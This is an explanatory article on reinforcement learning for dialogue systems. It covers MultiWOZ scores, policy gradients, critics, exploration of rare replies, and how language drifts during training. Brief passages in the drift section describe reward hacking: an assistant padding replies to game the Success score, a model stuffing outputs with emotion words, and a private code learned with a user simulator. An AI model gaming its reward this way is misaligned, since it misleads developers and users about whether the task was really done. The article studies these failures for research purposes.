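# Reinforcement learning for dialogue: the space of possible replies and why training produces unnatural language

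## Conversation as a decision problem

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some only chat, while task-oriented systems do a job such as booking a hotel room or finding a train. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains such a system by scoring what it does and making highly scored behaviour more likely. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of RL for dialogue to a 1997 paper by Levin and colleagues. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews the classic design, in which the system learned to choose abstract moves rather than words. One component turned the user's speech into an abstract code, a learned rule picked a move in response, and a separate generator put that move into words.

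Many newer systems do not divide the work this way. A pretrained language model reads the conversation and writes the reply itself, so training it to raise the score directly changes its wording. Such a system often gets better at its task while its sentences become less like what a person would say, which researchers call language drift.

One example is an assistant that books hotels in Cambridge. A user wants a cheap room in the north of the city with free parking, for two people and three nights from Friday, and also needs the hotel's phone number. The assistant sees only the first message, "I'm looking for a place to stay", and has to get from there to a booking.

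### How a language model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole reply $y$ after a conversation $h$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid h) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose that after the user's first message the model gives "What" a probability of 0.2, then "area" 0.3, then a question mark 0.5. The reply "What area?" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.03. To write a reply, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Long replies, even good ones, have very small probabilities because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

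Pretraining sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, over a huge body of text, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning narrows the model's output toward replies by applying the same kind of training to example replies. A hotel assistant, for instance, would learn from what human clerks wrote at the same point in similar conversations.

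### The parts of the decision

Unlike fine-tuning, which treats each reply as a text to match, RL treats a reply as an action with consequences, so it needs a description of the conversation as a decision process. The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the state consists of the dialogue history $h_t$, which is everything both sides have said up to turn $t$, and the user's goal $g$. The process is partially observable because the assistant sees the history but never the goal.

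The assistant's action $a_t$ is its reply. The user's answer is the next observation, and it joins the history. A reward function $R(h_t, a_t, g)$ attaches a number to the reply, and it may depend on the hidden goal, since whoever runs the training knows what the user was after. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the rule by which the system picks its action. When a language model writes the replies, the policy is simply the model's probabilities for each reply. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

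$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(h_t, a_t, g)\right]$$

The expectation averages over users' goals, the policy's sampled replies and users' answers. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so it favours short conversations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a booking worth 1 counts for 0.81 if it comes with the assistant's third reply ($t = 2$) and about 0.59 if it comes with the sixth.

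Young and colleagues had to treat the user's words as hidden, as well as the user's goal, because speech recognisers of the time got 15 to 30 percent of words wrong in many real settings. Their systems therefore kept a running probability distribution over all possible states, of which even a moderately sized system could have more than ten billion. Systems built on language models mostly condition on the written history instead, but the formulation has otherwise lasted well. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tutoring, document writing and medical consultation, with a hidden user goal, a score between 0 and 1 at the end of the conversation, and no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

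That single score at the end is typical. Feng and colleagues describe the common hand-written reward as a fixed positive number if the system achieves the goal and a fixed negative one if it does not. The problem is that six replies may share one number, which does not show which of them won or lost the booking. Wang and colleagues try to divide the credit among the turns. In one of their tutoring conversations, the largest share went to the first reply, where settling an ambiguity early mattered most.

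Dialogue also differs from the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, because it involves a sequence of turns. Lambert explains that in the standard form, one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt. In the hotel case, the assistant's reply strongly influences what the user says next, since a user who is asked about parking will answer that question.

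### MultiWOZ and its scores

Much of the research on booking assistants relies on *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 10,000 written dialogues between pairs of people recruited online. One person played a tourist with a set goal, and the other played an information centre clerk, standing in for the automated system. The seven subjects are hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains, taxis, the hospital and the police, and a single conversation can cover several of them.

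Four scores go with the corpus. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, give exact definitions of the two that concern the task:

- **Inform** is the percentage of conversations in which, for every subject in the user's goal, the last hotel, train or other item on offer satisfies the user's constraints.
- **Success** is the percentage that pass this test and in which the system also mentions every detail that the user needed to ask for.

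Each conversation either passes or fails Inform and Success, so an assistant that finds a cheap hotel in the north with parking but never gives the phone number passes Inform and fails Success.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many short word sequences a generated reply shares with the reply that the human clerk wrote at that point. The fourth score adds the others up, by a formula that later work usually credits to *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (2019):

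$$\text{Combined} = (\text{Inform} + \text{Success}) \times 0.5 + \text{BLEU}$$

Researchers use BLEU as a weak measure of fluency. If the clerk wrote "What part of town do you prefer?" and the assistant writes "Any preference on area?", the two share no words, though either would do. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that BLEU was designed for several reference texts, while MultiWOZ has one per turn, and that a conversation probably allows more valid replies than a translation does. *DORA* (2021) does not try to raise BLEU at all, on the ground that the recorded replies are what somebody happened to write, not the best way to meet the user's goal.

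Task scores are also flawed because the standard test inserts the system's replies into recorded conversations, as Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) note in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the system asks about price where the clerk in the recording asked about area, the next user message still answers the question about area, so the system can pass or fail based on an unrealistic exchange.

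Adding the scores together also hides differences between systems. Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored thirteen systems with one set of scripts. LAVA, which was trained with RL, reached 95.9 on Inform and 93.5 on Success but had the lowest BLEU, 10.8 against a common set of references. HDSA, which was trained without RL, had the highest BLEU, 20.7, but reached only 87.9 on Inform and 79.4 on Success. The formula above gives them nearly equal totals, 105.5 for LAVA and 104.35 for HDSA, even though LAVA met more of the users' goals and HDSA wrote more like the human clerks.

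Researchers still use MultiWOZ with large language models. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) reports the same four scores. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the corpus alongside tau-bench, a newer test in which the assistant must also operate software for the user.

### Why imitation is not enough

The human clerks in MultiWOZ did not always succeed. When Nekvinda and Dušek scored the recorded conversations with their own scripts, the humans got 93.7 on Inform and 90.9 on Success, so roughly one conversation in eleven counted as a failure. Some of these failures come from the scoring, since matching hotels and trains more leniently raises Success to 96.6. Others are probably real, and a model trained by imitation learns to copy them, because supervised fine-tuning gives the reply of a clerk who forgot the phone number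 the same weight as the reply of one who gave it.

Another limitation of imitation, Kwan and colleagues observe, is that a model trained to predict the next move does not account for what that move leads to. Questions about parking and breakfast may be equally common in the recordings, but for this user only the parking question brings the booking closer.

When an assistant trained on recorded conversations talks to live users, its small mistakes lead to situations that the recordings do not contain, where it makes more mistakes. *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (2018) suggests this compounding of errors as the likely reason why a model trained on recordings did poorly in live interaction. The model's success rate rose after people showed it the right move in those new situations, and RL then raised it further.

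Imitation is still necessary. RL can only reinforce bookings that the policy already completes at least occasionally, and a policy that starts out badly completes few. Kwan and colleagues call this the cold start problem. Training therefore usually begins with pretraining, followed by supervised fine-tuning and then RL.

### Learning from reward

The most direct method is the policy gradient. The system holds a number of conversations, and training then raises the probability of each reply in proportion to how far the reward that followed exceeded a baseline, lowering it where the reward fell short. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $G_t$ for the total reward from turn $t$ onwards, $b$ for the baseline, and no discount:

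$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,(G_t - b)\right]$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular recent variant, uses the average reward from a group of attempts at the same task as its baseline. Suppose the assistant tries the Cambridge booking four times and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The baseline is 0.5, so training makes every reply in the two successful conversations more probable and every reply in the other two less probable. (GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the baseline by the spread of the rewards.) If the assistant wrote a garbled sentence on the way to a correct booking, that sentence becomes more probable too.

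A critic offers a finer judgement. It is a learned estimate of how much future reward a reply will bring, and its other name, Q-function, comes from the usual symbol:

$$Q^{\pi}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, h_t = h,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ turns later, with the policy $\pi$ choosing all the replies after $a$. Lubis and colleagues train their critic to make its estimate for this turn equal the reward received now plus the discounted estimate for the next turn. After "somewhere cheap in the north", a good critic would value "Do you need parking?" above the offer of an expensive hotel in the centre, even though neither brings a reward yet. Good critics are hard to train in dialogue. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the late reward and the variety of ways in which users with the same goal express themselves. Feng and colleagues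 found that a critic made their training less stable, so they did without one. They set the discount to zero, so that each reply was judged only by its own immediate reward, which a separate model had learned to assign.

Reinforcement learning for dialogue needs conversations to learn from, and in online RL the current policy generates new ones during training. One of the methods that Young and colleagues review needed around 100,000 dialogues, far more than real users will normally provide. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a program that plays the human side. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulator is a trained model, which the researchers freeze before they optimise the assistant against it with GRPO. The simulated user's words enter the conversation history, but the update applies only to the assistant's words.

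Offline RL learns from a fixed set of recorded conversations, with no new interaction. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) describes the aim as finding the best policy using data from a possibly mediocre one. This goes beyond imitation because the rewards show which recorded replies worked. The characteristic danger, as Lubis and colleagues explain, is that the critic may greatly overestimate the value of a reply that nobody gave in the recordings, because it has no data on such replies. The policy then shifts towards that reply, and there is no live user whose response could correct the estimate.

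Whichever way the data arrive, it helps to know how far training has moved the policy from where it began. The customary measure is the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from which RL started:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid h) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Its value also depends on which model comes first. Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the reference model gives them equal probability while the trained policy produces the first 90% of the time. The divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms) with the policy first, as in the formula, and about 0.51 with the reference model first. Putting the policy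 first weights each reply by how often the policy produces it. A reply that the policy has stopped producing therefore adds nothing to the sum, however common it was before, while a frequent reply that has almost no probability under the reference model adds a lot.

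## How many replies are possible and how few are usable

GPT-2, the language model in many dialogue experiments, picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. A reply of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, can therefore take

$$50{,}257^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

different forms. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would by now have checked about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Nearly all of them are nonsense. *GPT-Critic*, an offline RL method for booking dialogues, starts from this difficulty: an "astronomical" action space in which correct sentences are "very sparse".

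### Counting the sequences that resemble text

Nobody can list the sensible sequences, but information theory offers a way to estimate how many there are. A hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can come out in about $10^{30}$ ways. The most likely single outcome is a hundred heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs of a hundred flips, because almost every run contains around ten tails. Runs with around ten tails are called typical. The usual estimate is that there are about $10^{14}$ of them, each with a similar, tiny probability, and together they account for nearly all the runs that occur.

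The estimated number of typical sequences is $B^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps and $B = e^H$. $H$ is the average entropy per step, a measure of uncertainty, and $B$ is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. For the coin, $B$ is about 1.38. Suppose, for illustration, that $B$ is 20 for a model of human text. Then about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, sequences of 20 tokens are typical of the model, which is a share of about $10^{-68}$ of all possible sequences of that length.

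*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor $B$ for real models. On a story-writing task, it was 4.05 for one pretrained model and 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. Over 20 tokens, those values give about $10^{12}$ and $3 \times 10^{7}$ typical sequences, so the guess of $B = 20$ was generous. The measured values run low because each token was drawn only from the most probable 90% and every story followed a prompt that had already narrowed the options. The estimate is also accurate only for long sequences, so for 20 tokens it gives a rough order of magnitude. Even so, no plausible correction would make up a factor of $10^{68}$.

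### Grammar, fit and usefulness

A sentence can resemble human text and still be no help with a hotel booking. A usable reply is grammatical, fits the conversation and serves its purpose. These are possible answers to the user's first message, "I'm looking for a place to stay":

| Reply | Grammatical | Fits the conversation | Advances the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parking the of seven cheap is" | no | no | no |
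| "The museum closes at five on Sundays." | yes | no | no |
| "Cambridge is a lovely city to stay in." | yes | yes | no |
| "Which part of town, and what price range?" | yes | yes | yes |

Whether a reply is grammatical depends only on the reply, but whether it fits also depends on the conversation so far. The question about price is a good reply now, but it would be a poor one if the user had already asked for somewhere cheap. Usefulness also depends on the user's hidden goal. For example, a question about parking doesn't help a user who is coming by train.

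A pretrained model's probabilities reflect fairly well whether a reply is grammatical and fits the conversation, because most of the text the model learned from is grammatical and coherent. They are a much weaker guide to whether the reply is useful, so RL has to supply that information through the reward.

Even systems that choose among abstract moves can choose ones that don't suit the conversation. Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018), in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*, describe a hand-built "execution mask" that sets the probability of unsuitable moves to zero. For instance, it stops the system from offering information about a venue before the user has said what kind they want. Without the mask, the policy has to learn by trial and error which moves to avoid.

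### Tokens or whole replies as actions

So far an action has meant a whole reply, but many training programs treat each token as an action and each unfinished reply as a state. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) describes the gain as a reduction from $|V|^l$ to $|V| \times l$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $l$ is the length of the reply. For 20 GPT-2 tokens, this reduces the number from $10^{94}$ to about a million. The million includes only the options available while producing one reply. There are still $10^{94}$ different replies, because each token leads to its own set of continuations.

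Generating a reply token by token makes the search easier only if there is some feedback on how well the reply is going before it is complete. Suppose an excellent reply consists of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in five. Random sampling would produce the whole reply about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. With reliable feedback after every token, finding it would take about five tries per token, or about a hundred in total.

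Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for a simplified class of models. They start from the coverage coefficient, which compares the best policy $\pi^*$ with the pretrained model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h,\,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)}$$

The coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any reply, and roughly the number of replies one must draw from the pretrained model before a high reward appears by chance. Deliberate exploration can reduce how many replies need a score, but the model must still generate at least on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ replies, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the pretrained model. Foster and colleagues show that, under further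 assumptions, coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole replies, a much weaker requirement.

In ordinary training no feedback arrives in the middle of a reply. The basic policy gradient then gives every token the same weight, since the logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_i (G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

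*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) tested whether treating each token as a separate action helps in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where each episode is a single reply. It compared two simple policy gradient methods, one treating each token as an action and the other treating the whole reply as one action. GPT-4 judged the results against reference texts. On summaries of forum posts, the whole-reply method won 70.7% of comparisons and the token method 70.4%. On requests to an assistant, with a Llama model, the figures were 55.3% and 52.3%. The two methods also used different baselines, so the small gaps mean little, but treating the reply as a single action evidently did not make the results worse.

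### Which reply, and which words, earned the reward

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) divides credit assignment in conversations of several replies into two questions: how much of the final reward each action deserves, and how to spread that amount over the action's tokens.

It is hard to divide credit among replies because most of them affect the outcome and, as Weisz and colleagues point out, the system may never be in the same state twice. A fair test of "Do you need parking?" would restart the conversation from the same point many times, with and without the question. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids such tests because the number of conversations needed grows exponentially with the number of turns. Testing four alternatives at each of six turns would require $4^6$, or 4,096, conversations. *MICA* instead combines the immediate reward for each turn with the total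 reward from that turn onwards.

Within a reply, some words matter more than others. *VETTA* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which an agent picks up a book and switches on a desk lamp. The final action earned a credit of 1.875, which per-token adjustments then raised to 2.296 for "desklamp" and 2.316 for the lamp's number. These adjustments average zero over the full response, so they move credit between words without changing the response's total credit. *How Much, Then Where* notes that in methods that average over all tokens, a long action has more influence than a short one with the same credit. A 30-token reply would count ten times as much as the three-token "What area?"

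Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, consider words an unnatural unit for planning a conversation. Their system for the Google Assistant picks whole utterances from a short list and joins several into a reply. Each choice then has far fewer options, but each conversation involves more choices, and credit for the outcome has to be divided among them.

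### What pretraining already solves

The figure of $10^{94}$ applies to a model that knows no language. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe and colleagues, 2021) shows how poorly RL alone trains such a model. The agent received a picture and an answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and had to write a question with that answer. A separate question-answering model supplied the reward. With RL alone and a vocabulary of 14,810 words, 1% of the agent's questions led to the right answer after 100,000 training episodes, and one sample was just the word "Amazing" repeated. An agent that had first learned to imitate human questions scored 38%, and RL raised this to 41%. Without imitation, RL reached 34% when the agent could choose only words to which GPT-2, prompted with 100 sample questions, gave a probability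 above 0.0075. At most 133 words can exceed that threshold at any step.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the number of possible replies is no longer much of a practical concern. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000, they found that after the first token of a reply, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step and the top 16 had more than 90%. They attribute earlier reports that simple policy gradients fail on language to models with random or weak starting points. RL methods often use a critic to reduce the noise in each update, which introduces some systematic error. In their own training runs, the reward was highest with the least noise reduction, which supports their argument.

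This is a strong objection, and it means that most of the sequences in the raw count can be ignored. A fine-tuned assistant hardly ever produces incoherent strings of words, so RL does not have to discover grammar among $10^{94}$ sequences. But pretraining does not guarantee that the most valuable replies are among the probable ones.

### Rare replies of high value

Suppose that the assistant usually asks for one detail at a time, but once in a thousand attempts asks for the area, price, dates and parking together. That reply could complete the booking at the third turn instead of the sixth and so earn a larger discounted reward. The chance that a reply of probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ draws is

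$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the better question has probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of sampling it at least once is 0.5% with five draws and 63% with a thousand. Policy-gradient training directly reinforces only the replies that are sampled, so with five draws per context it will nearly always miss the better question.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models for producing one particular line from a film, with no credit for anything short of it, and counted how often the line appeared in 10,000 samples before and after RL:

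| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so the researchers also fine-tuned each one to make the line more or less common. When they raised the starting probability to between 8% and 43%, all four models ended above 92%. When they suppressed it to 0%, none recovered.

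When Qwen3-1.7B instead received partial credit for how closely its text matched the line, it produced the line nearly half the time. On a competition mathematics problem, another model's accuracy rose from 3.9% to only 10.2% with a reward for the final answer, but to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. Rarity therefore does the most harm when the reward is all or nothing, as it is for a booking that either succeeds or fails.

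*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy, deliberately encouraging novel and diverse responses instead of relying on chance. It measures a task's difficulty by the average number of samples needed to get a correct response, which is $1/p$ for random sampling, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct.

### Drawing more replies, or better ones

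*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (Cho, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in everyday chat. It starts with a standard offline method in which the policy generates $L$ candidate replies for each recorded context, a critic picks the best, and fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate it. If good replies are rare, the candidates will seldom include one when $L$ is small.

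Their first theorem concerns the size of $L$. Let $\pi'_L$ be the policy that always gives the best of $L$ replies drawn from $\pi$, as judged by $Q^\pi$, and let $V$ be the expected total reward from a state onwards. The theorem states that for $N \ge M \ge 1$,

$$V^{\pi'_N}(s) \ge V^{\pi'_M}(s)$$

For a single turn, drawing more candidate replies can raise the value of the best one but never lower it. If one reply in a thousand is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the expected value of the best candidate is 0.005 with five draws and 0.63 with a thousand.

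The theorem can fail when a conversation lasts several turns. $Q^\pi$ values a reply as if the old policy will write all the later ones, but the improved policy will write them. Suppose the old policy is equally likely to open with either of two replies. The first ends the conversation with a reward of 0.5. The second leads to another turn, where the old policy gets a reward of 1 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, so $Q^\pi$ values this opening at 0.4. Choosing the best of two candidates at each turn gives an average reward of 0.535. Choosing the best of ten gives only 0.50, because it almost never picks the second opening, even though that opening would be worth more than 0.5 with the best of ten chosen at the next turn. $\pi'_L$ is still always at least as good as $\pi$. Both results also assume an exact critic. With a learned critic, more candidates mean more chances to pick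 a reply that the critic overrates.

Cho and colleagues trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a corpus of about 13,000 everyday English conversations, and tested it with another chatbot simulating the user. Its scores generally rose with the number of candidate replies.

But extra candidates take more computation, so the second theorem is about where they come from. If one source of replies has a higher average value than another, the best of $L$ replies from that source should lead to at least as much reward. The proof also assumes that the values from both sources vary by about the same amount. Otherwise, the source with the lower average can lead to more reward. For example, if a source gives 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, five draws will include a 1 with a probability of 92%. The best of the five is therefore worth about 0.92 on average, compared with 0.5 from a source that always gives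 0.5.

To find a better source, Cho and colleagues use two critics in what they call a dual-granularity Q-function:

1. A classifier assigns every recorded reply to one of 19 topics, such as music or travel.
2. A coarse critic learns how valuable a reply on each topic would be in a given context, and the topic with the highest value wins.
3. A separate generator writes five replies on that topic.
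4. A fine critic picks the best of the five, and the chat model learns to imitate it.

The fine critic scored candidates from this generator 8.7 to 10.1% higher on average than those from models trained by the standard method. The coarse critic often selected the current topic, and it also favored travel, perhaps because conversations about travel in the corpus are longer. But the generator kept to its assigned topic only 28 to 36% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The instruction had some effect, but most candidates were on other topics, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the topic well.

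The reward favored replies that differed from stock phrases such as "I don't know", expressed surprise, ran longer, or asked questions, and the automatic evaluation measured the same four qualities. In conversation with the simulator, GPT-2's replies averaged 11.3 tokens after imitation alone, 13.8 after standard training and 15.6 with the two critics. Such figures confirm that the method raises its own reward, but they are not evidence of better conversation.

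Ten native speakers chatted with the systems and rated them from 0 to 2. They found all four pretrained models more engaging when trained with the two critics than with standard training. T5 improved most, from 0.7 to 1.3. Ratings for "quality", meaning coherence and grammar, rose for T5 and GODEL but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 for GPT-2 and from 1.5 to 1.4 for DialoGPT. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so differences that small may be due to chance.

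## What makes a reply unnatural and how this is measured

A low rating for "quality" does not show what was wrong with a reply. Some departures from human language are obvious in a single sentence, while others appear only when someone compares hundreds of replies or checks them against the facts. A workable definition is that a reply is unnatural if a competent speaker in the assistant's place, with the same purpose and the same listener, would be very unlikely to write it. These invented replies from the hotel assistant illustrate six kinds:

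| Kind | Unnatural reply | What a clerk might write |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | "Hotel north you want cheap it parking have." | "There's a cheap hotel in the north with parking." |
| Repetition | "It has parking parking parking parking." | "It has parking." |
| Shifted meaning | "I've booked you a museum for three nights." | "I've booked you a guesthouse for three nights." |
| Private code | "The Alder is a pleasant hotel", to a user simulator that has learned to take "pleasant" as "has free parking" | "The Alder has free parking." |
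| Verbal tic | "Great choice! Cambridge is a vibrant tapestry of places to stay." | "Sure, which part of town?" |
| Excessive density | "Friday-start north-side budget-room availability confirmed, parking-inclusive." | "Yes, there's a cheap room in the north from Friday, with parking." |

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, observed several of these problems at once. They trained one model to translate French picture captions into English and another to translate that English into German, with a reward that depended only on the German. The English soon deteriorated. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child, although nothing in the training data connected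 the two words.

A private code is harder to notice because the sentence may be fluent and true. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) gives the example of "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures in a guessing game but still led the model's training partner to the right one. The most recent complaint is excessive density, which *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) documents in current models.

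### Drift, reward hacking and loss of variety

Language drift is a change in the language, whereas reward hacking means that a high score does not reflect what the designers wanted. Either can happen without the other. The translation chain produced better German, so "punk" was drift without reward hacking. A hotel assistant could hack the reward without drift by reciting, in perfect English, the phone number, address and postcode of every hotel it mentions, because the Success score rewards it for any detail the user might have needed.

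The two can also coincide. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with RL to name the emotions in recordings. The score ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower it and might match the correct answer, and the model began to produce long outputs full of emotion words. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, exclude such cases and study only new language that is internally coherent. That suits their question, but a reply full of emotion words counts as both if drift is defined more broadly, as the gradual loss of human form or meaning while a model is trained for another goal.

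Loss of variety is a property of many replies together. An assistant that opens every conversation with "What part of town do you prefer?" writes a natural sentence each time, though a group of clerks would not all choose the same one. Some definitions of drift include this loss. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the policy, averaged over prompts, which for a conversation $h$ is

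$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so the formula is useful in proofs but not for measurement. Because $P_{\text{human}}$ comes first in the divergence, a model can also score worse for lacking variety than for writing gibberish. Suppose people would give a hundred different replies equally often. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise replies just as people do has a divergence of 0.69. A model that gives one of the hundred replies 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the others has a divergence of 4.5, although it never writes an unnatural sentence. If the policy came first, gibberish would increase the divergence far more.

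*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites a study of news texts in which human writers differed more from one another than from any of the language models. The human texts had more varied grammar than the models' but less varied vocabulary. A model can therefore closely resemble an average writer but still lack the range of a group of writers.

The sampling method can cause repetition without any RL. If a program always picks the most probable token, it can fall into a loop in which each repetition makes the next one more probable. Pretrained models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves even with random sampling. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, found that Llama 3 8B, with no training beyond pretraining, had written "Deborah" 308 times in one document. Repetition is evidence of drift only if it increases during training while the sampling method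 and the length limit stay the same.

### Hard cases for the definition

RL can train a model to mix languages in its replies. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes early training runs on mathematics and coding problems whose outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but not what users would want. Sullivan and Koller consider it unclear whether such mixing is drift, since bilingual people do it too. The answer is clearer if naturalness depends on the listener. A clerk would not use a Russian word in a reply to someone who has written only English, but might do so for a customer who mixes English and Russian.

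When a user writes in a dialect, whether a reply is unnatural also depends on whom the model is compared with. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) tested whether models move towards the user's variety of English. After post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, they hardly moved towards African American English. Common measures of style matching missed this because they count function words such as "the" and "of", which do not distinguish the varieties. A friend from the same community would probably answer differently from the models, but many hotel clerks would also reply in standard English.

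Experts' shorthand is natural among experts. A hotel clerk might write "2 pax, 3n from Fri, N, pkg" to another clerk, but the same note would baffle a tourist. Software developers call the style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish", and Sullivan and Koller reproduce an example: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means "Only owners can merge." Programmers can probably work out the original because they use "land" for merging code, but it gives them no more information than the plain version.

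The last case is a fluent reply that no person would write. If a user asks for a place to stay, an assistant might produce a table of fourteen hotels with prices, distances and parking charges, and then offer to draft an email to any of them. The reply is clear and correct, but no clerk would type all that in answer to one short message. It is unnatural by the definition above, though a user may still prefer it to anything a clerk would write.

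So text can be unlike human writing without being hard to understand or bad. Human writing can also be hard to understand, as insurance contracts often are, and a natural reply can be bad. "The Alder has free parking" is natural and easy to understand, but it is a bad reply if the Alder has no car park. Training a model to sound more human would not correct that mistake.

### Perplexity and BLEU

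Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to an outside language model, one that is not itself being trained. If $q$ stands for that model's probabilities, the perplexity of a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid h, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

When every token has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Broken grammar usually raises perplexity, but dull repetition can lower it. Suppose a reply is one short sentence written ten times. The outside model gives each token a probability of one in twenty the first time and 0.9 in the nine copies, which it can predict from the earlier text. The whole reply has a perplexity of about 1.5, so it appears far more fluent than an ordinary answer.

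How much repetition lowers a message's log-probability depends on the outside model that scores it. The one that Lazaridou and colleagues used gave a log-probability of −442 to messages from a model trained by RL with no penalty for drift, one of which repeated "camping" over and over. Messages from a model trained only to write captions scored about −9.

Perplexity also gives little information about meaning. Lee and colleagues added the English message's log-probability under a language model to the reward, and in another version they also rewarded messages that matched the picture. Without the picture reward, the English was slightly more probable under the language model but further from the correct translation. It also contained too many quotation marks, which are common in the text language models are trained on but rare in captions.

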